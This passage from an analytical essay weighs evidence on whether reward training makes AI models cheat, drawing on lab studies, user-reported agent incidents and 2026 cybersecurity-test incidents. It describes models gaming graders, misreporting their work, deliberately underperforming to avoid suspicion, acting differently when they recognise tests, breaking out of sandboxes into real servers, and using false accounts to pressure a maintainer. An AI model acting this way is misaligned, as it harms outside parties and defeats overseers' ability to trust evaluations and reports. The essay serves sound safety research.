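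These results count against a strong form of premise 2, that reward training makes bad goals more or less inevitable, but they do not refute Anthropic's. Both companies found that a model learns something broader than the behaviour it is rewarded for, so it matters a great deal what developers reward and how the model understands it. A developer who rewards honesty in some conversations and successful cheating in others could be pushing the model towards both honesty and cheating more generally.

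The count of 44 improvements out of 53 also doesn't show how large they were, and many of the tests measure related things. Højmark and colleagues raise a harder problem for all such tests. A model that had merely learned that graders reward honesty would also score well, but might stop being honest where it expected nobody to grade it. The greater resistance to harmful prompts is some evidence of a deeper change, because those prompts are direct requests for bad behaviour, but it doesn't show what the model does when it believes it is unobserved.

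### What people report from real use

Laboratory tests can exaggerate a problem if researchers build tasks with obvious loopholes. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported publicly, mainly on sites where programmers discuss their work. A language model sorted the incidents into categories and rated their severity.

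| Category | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy | 328 | 9.1% |
| Unauthorised access | 237 | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 217 | 6.0% |
| Test tampering | 45 | 1.2% |

An incident can belong to several categories. A further 43 per cent of reports are labelled "other misalignment". About 79 per cent involved no real damage or a minor loss. The classifier rated 121 incidents, or 3.4 per cent, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. According to the collection, its contents are "reports, not verified events".

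These figures do not show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. They also don't show which kinds of misbehaviour are most common, because people complain about what they notice and what annoys them. If users reported one in ten deleted databases but only one in ten thousand faked test results, equal numbers of reports would mean that faked results were a thousand times as common. Programmers are also overrepresented, and reports will rise as more people use agents, even if the agents improve.

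The small share of reward hacking may therefore mean that users rarely see it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. The problems are worst on large or difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. On very difficult, long tasks, the models often cheat without clearly saying so, and usually don't mention it when they work on the same project later. This is one researcher's experience rather than a measurement, but it suggests that complaints from ordinary users would miss the most on difficult tasks with hard-to-check results.

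*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 cases, 16 of them previously undocumented, as told by the researchers who were there. In one, a video-game agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to feign success, much as Ring and Orseau's imaginary agents do with a delusion box. These first-hand accounts are more trustworthy than anonymous complaints, but Dharna, Lu and colleagues chose them for being surprising, so they too show only what can happen.

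The collection also includes successes, such as an unconventional move in 2016 that helped the Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same trial-and-error search produces both discoveries and loopholes. If they are right, training a system to stop finding unexpected solutions would also remove much of what makes it useful. This supports the worry about premise 2 but doesn't imply that the loopholes will be catastrophic.

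### Better aims or better knowledge of the grader

Low rates of cheating in the newest models are reassuring only if the models behave the same way outside tests. Højmark and colleagues report that in June 2026, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table. The tests differ, so the two results cannot be compared directly, but something may have changed between the two models.

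OpenAI may have closed loopholes in its training, or rewarded honesty more effectively, so that its models are less inclined to cheat. Or newer models may be better at recognising tests. Suppose a model recognises four tests out of five and never cheats in those, but cheats in a quarter of the rest. Its measured rate of cheating is 5 per cent. If it correctly recognises that real work is not a test, it will cheat in 25 per cent of that work.

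A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that this is a real possibility. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
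| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to Fable 5.1 but cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, so its aims may also have improved. The line might have helped a well-meaning model by telling it that the people running the task cared about its behavior as well as the result. Separating these explanations would require a test like the o3 experiment, in which the model believes that the grader and the developers want different things.

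The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 seemed to cheat so rarely that peralice first suspected the grader of raising false alarms. peralice then found that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. Its rate of cheating on these tasks averaged about 10 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5's about 30 per cent. Both had scored 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's scenarios, so a model's rate of cheating evidently depends a great deal on the test.

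Researchers have also looked inside models for signs that they are thinking about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed such signs in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, these signs increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so some of what it had learned in training depended on thinking about the grader.

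In another reported case, Claude Mythos Preview gained access to answers it was not supposed to see. It then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A check only for impossibly high scores would have missed this. The case shows that a model can take detection into account, though not that this model often hides its cheating.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models answered questions and then reported whether their answers were correct. When audits were rare, training inadvertently taught the models to claim they were right regardless of the truth, much as the analysis of imperfectly monitored rules would predict. The researchers compare the danger to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran more cleanly under inspection than on the road.

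The evidence does not yet favour one explanation for the whole decline. Some of the newest models probably behave better, since rates have fallen even on tasks that don't mention a test. But as models become better at recognising tests, each further fall in the measured rate is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Monitoring models' real work, with random checks they can't predict, would be more informative than another benchmark.

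### The cybersecurity-test incidents of 2026

In several tests during 2026, the cheating affected people outside the laboratory. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that the public could download.

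In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour in the four incidents misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, even when this affected other people's computers. It found no attempt at concealment. As far as Anthropic could tell, the models had no hidden plan and didn't set out to hurt anyone.

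This is the kind of harm without malice that Wiener described, but it is much smaller in scale and less clear-cut than his examples because the testers had told the models something false. A person who damaged a real building after being told it was a film set would share the blame with whoever told them so, but would be reckless to carry on after seeing that someone lived there. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, and had a commercial interest in finding them careless rather than deceitful.

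A separate incident did involve deception. In July, the AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test with internet access on and safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real software project and used false accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, Scientific American) reports that agents built on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions online. The institute says no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

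In another test in July, OpenAI agents left the isolated environment where they were supposed to solve cybersecurity problems. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where the solutions were stored. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an essay on the collection of user reports, treats this as one of the worst known cases of reward hacking.

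These incidents bear on premise 1, that very capable AI systems will exist. The agents found a previously unknown security flaw and used it to help break into a company's servers, which is work for a skilled specialist. Breaking into computers would also help a system gain power. But the argument for catastrophe requires systems that are very good at many such things, and one ability does not show that such systems will exist.

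They provide much weaker support for premise 4, that a system will prevail over people who try to stop it. The agents got past ordinary security measures, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. Getting past the defences of a company that didn't expect an attack does little to show that a system could keep power once people know what is happening.

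Newer models are not always safer in this respect. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. The institute ran the tests in simulation, so no real systems were at risk, and it switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks. The rates therefore measure what the model attempts, not what customers could make it do. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios, which shows how little we can infer about one kind of task from results on another.

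### Whether the pursuit of reward explains the incidents

The models in these incidents may have been pursuing a high score, or they may have believed that nothing around them was real. They may instead have been trying to finish their assigned task, regardless of what was scored. What would stop an attack depends on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | If the model learns that the target is real | If the model learns that nobody will score the result |
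|---|---|---|
| It thinks everything is simulated | It stops | It continues |
| It wants to finish the task | It continues | It continues |
| It wants a high score | It continues, unless it expects the grader to object | It stops |

The AI Security Institute tested whether a mistaken belief in a simulation explains the July incident. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it replayed the scenario and told Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The mistaken belief is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although the model might not have believed what the testers told it. In the same replays, newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their aims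 had improved.

The Hugging Face incident is the closest match to the pursuit of a score. The agents tried to get the solutions and looked for ways to fool the scorer, neither of which would have helped them solve the problems as intended. Turner would still call this gaming the specification, not optimising for reward. The agents tried to get a good result from the test's scorer, and there is no sign that they tried to reach whatever had computed their reward in training. They might also have thought that getting a good score was the task, as a keen but unscrupulous competitor would.

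Vaid's experiments suggest that those agents may also have copied each other. In a group that exchanges tens of thousands of messages, a few agents cheating could lead the rest to cheat, even if most of them wouldn't have done so alone. So the large number of agents taking part isn't evidence that they all independently wanted the same thing.

*Why do models task game* suggests a less dramatic explanation for cheating, which is that models may have a general tendency to bluff. Across many models, those that cheated more as agents were also more likely to make up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that doesn't exist. Models that misrepresented their work often showed no plan to deceive in their reasoning, and simply began to summarise what they had done. The evidence is weak, as the study acknowledges, because a developer's priorities could cause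 both the cheating and the made-up answers. A tendency to bluff also explains false reports better than it explains breaking into a company's servers, which takes sustained and skilful effort.

A strong drive to finish the task seems to be the best explanation for the four incidents in Anthropic's assessment. It accounts for the recklessness without assuming that a model had beliefs about a grader or tried to hide anything. Reward may still have caused that drive. If training rewarded finished tasks and seldom penalised damage along the way, it would have made a model more persistent and less cautious, even if the model never thought about reward.

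How to stop a model from breaking into outside systems depends on why it does so. If it is trying to raise its score, a grader that reliably deducts points for break-ins should stop it, at least while the model believes that someone is checking. If it is only trying to finish the task, it has to learn that some tasks should be left unfinished. The method from the o3 experiment could help distinguish these cases. Researchers could give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether the grader penalises attacks on outsiders, teach both that the developers forbid such attacks, and compare how often each copy attacks in a simulation.
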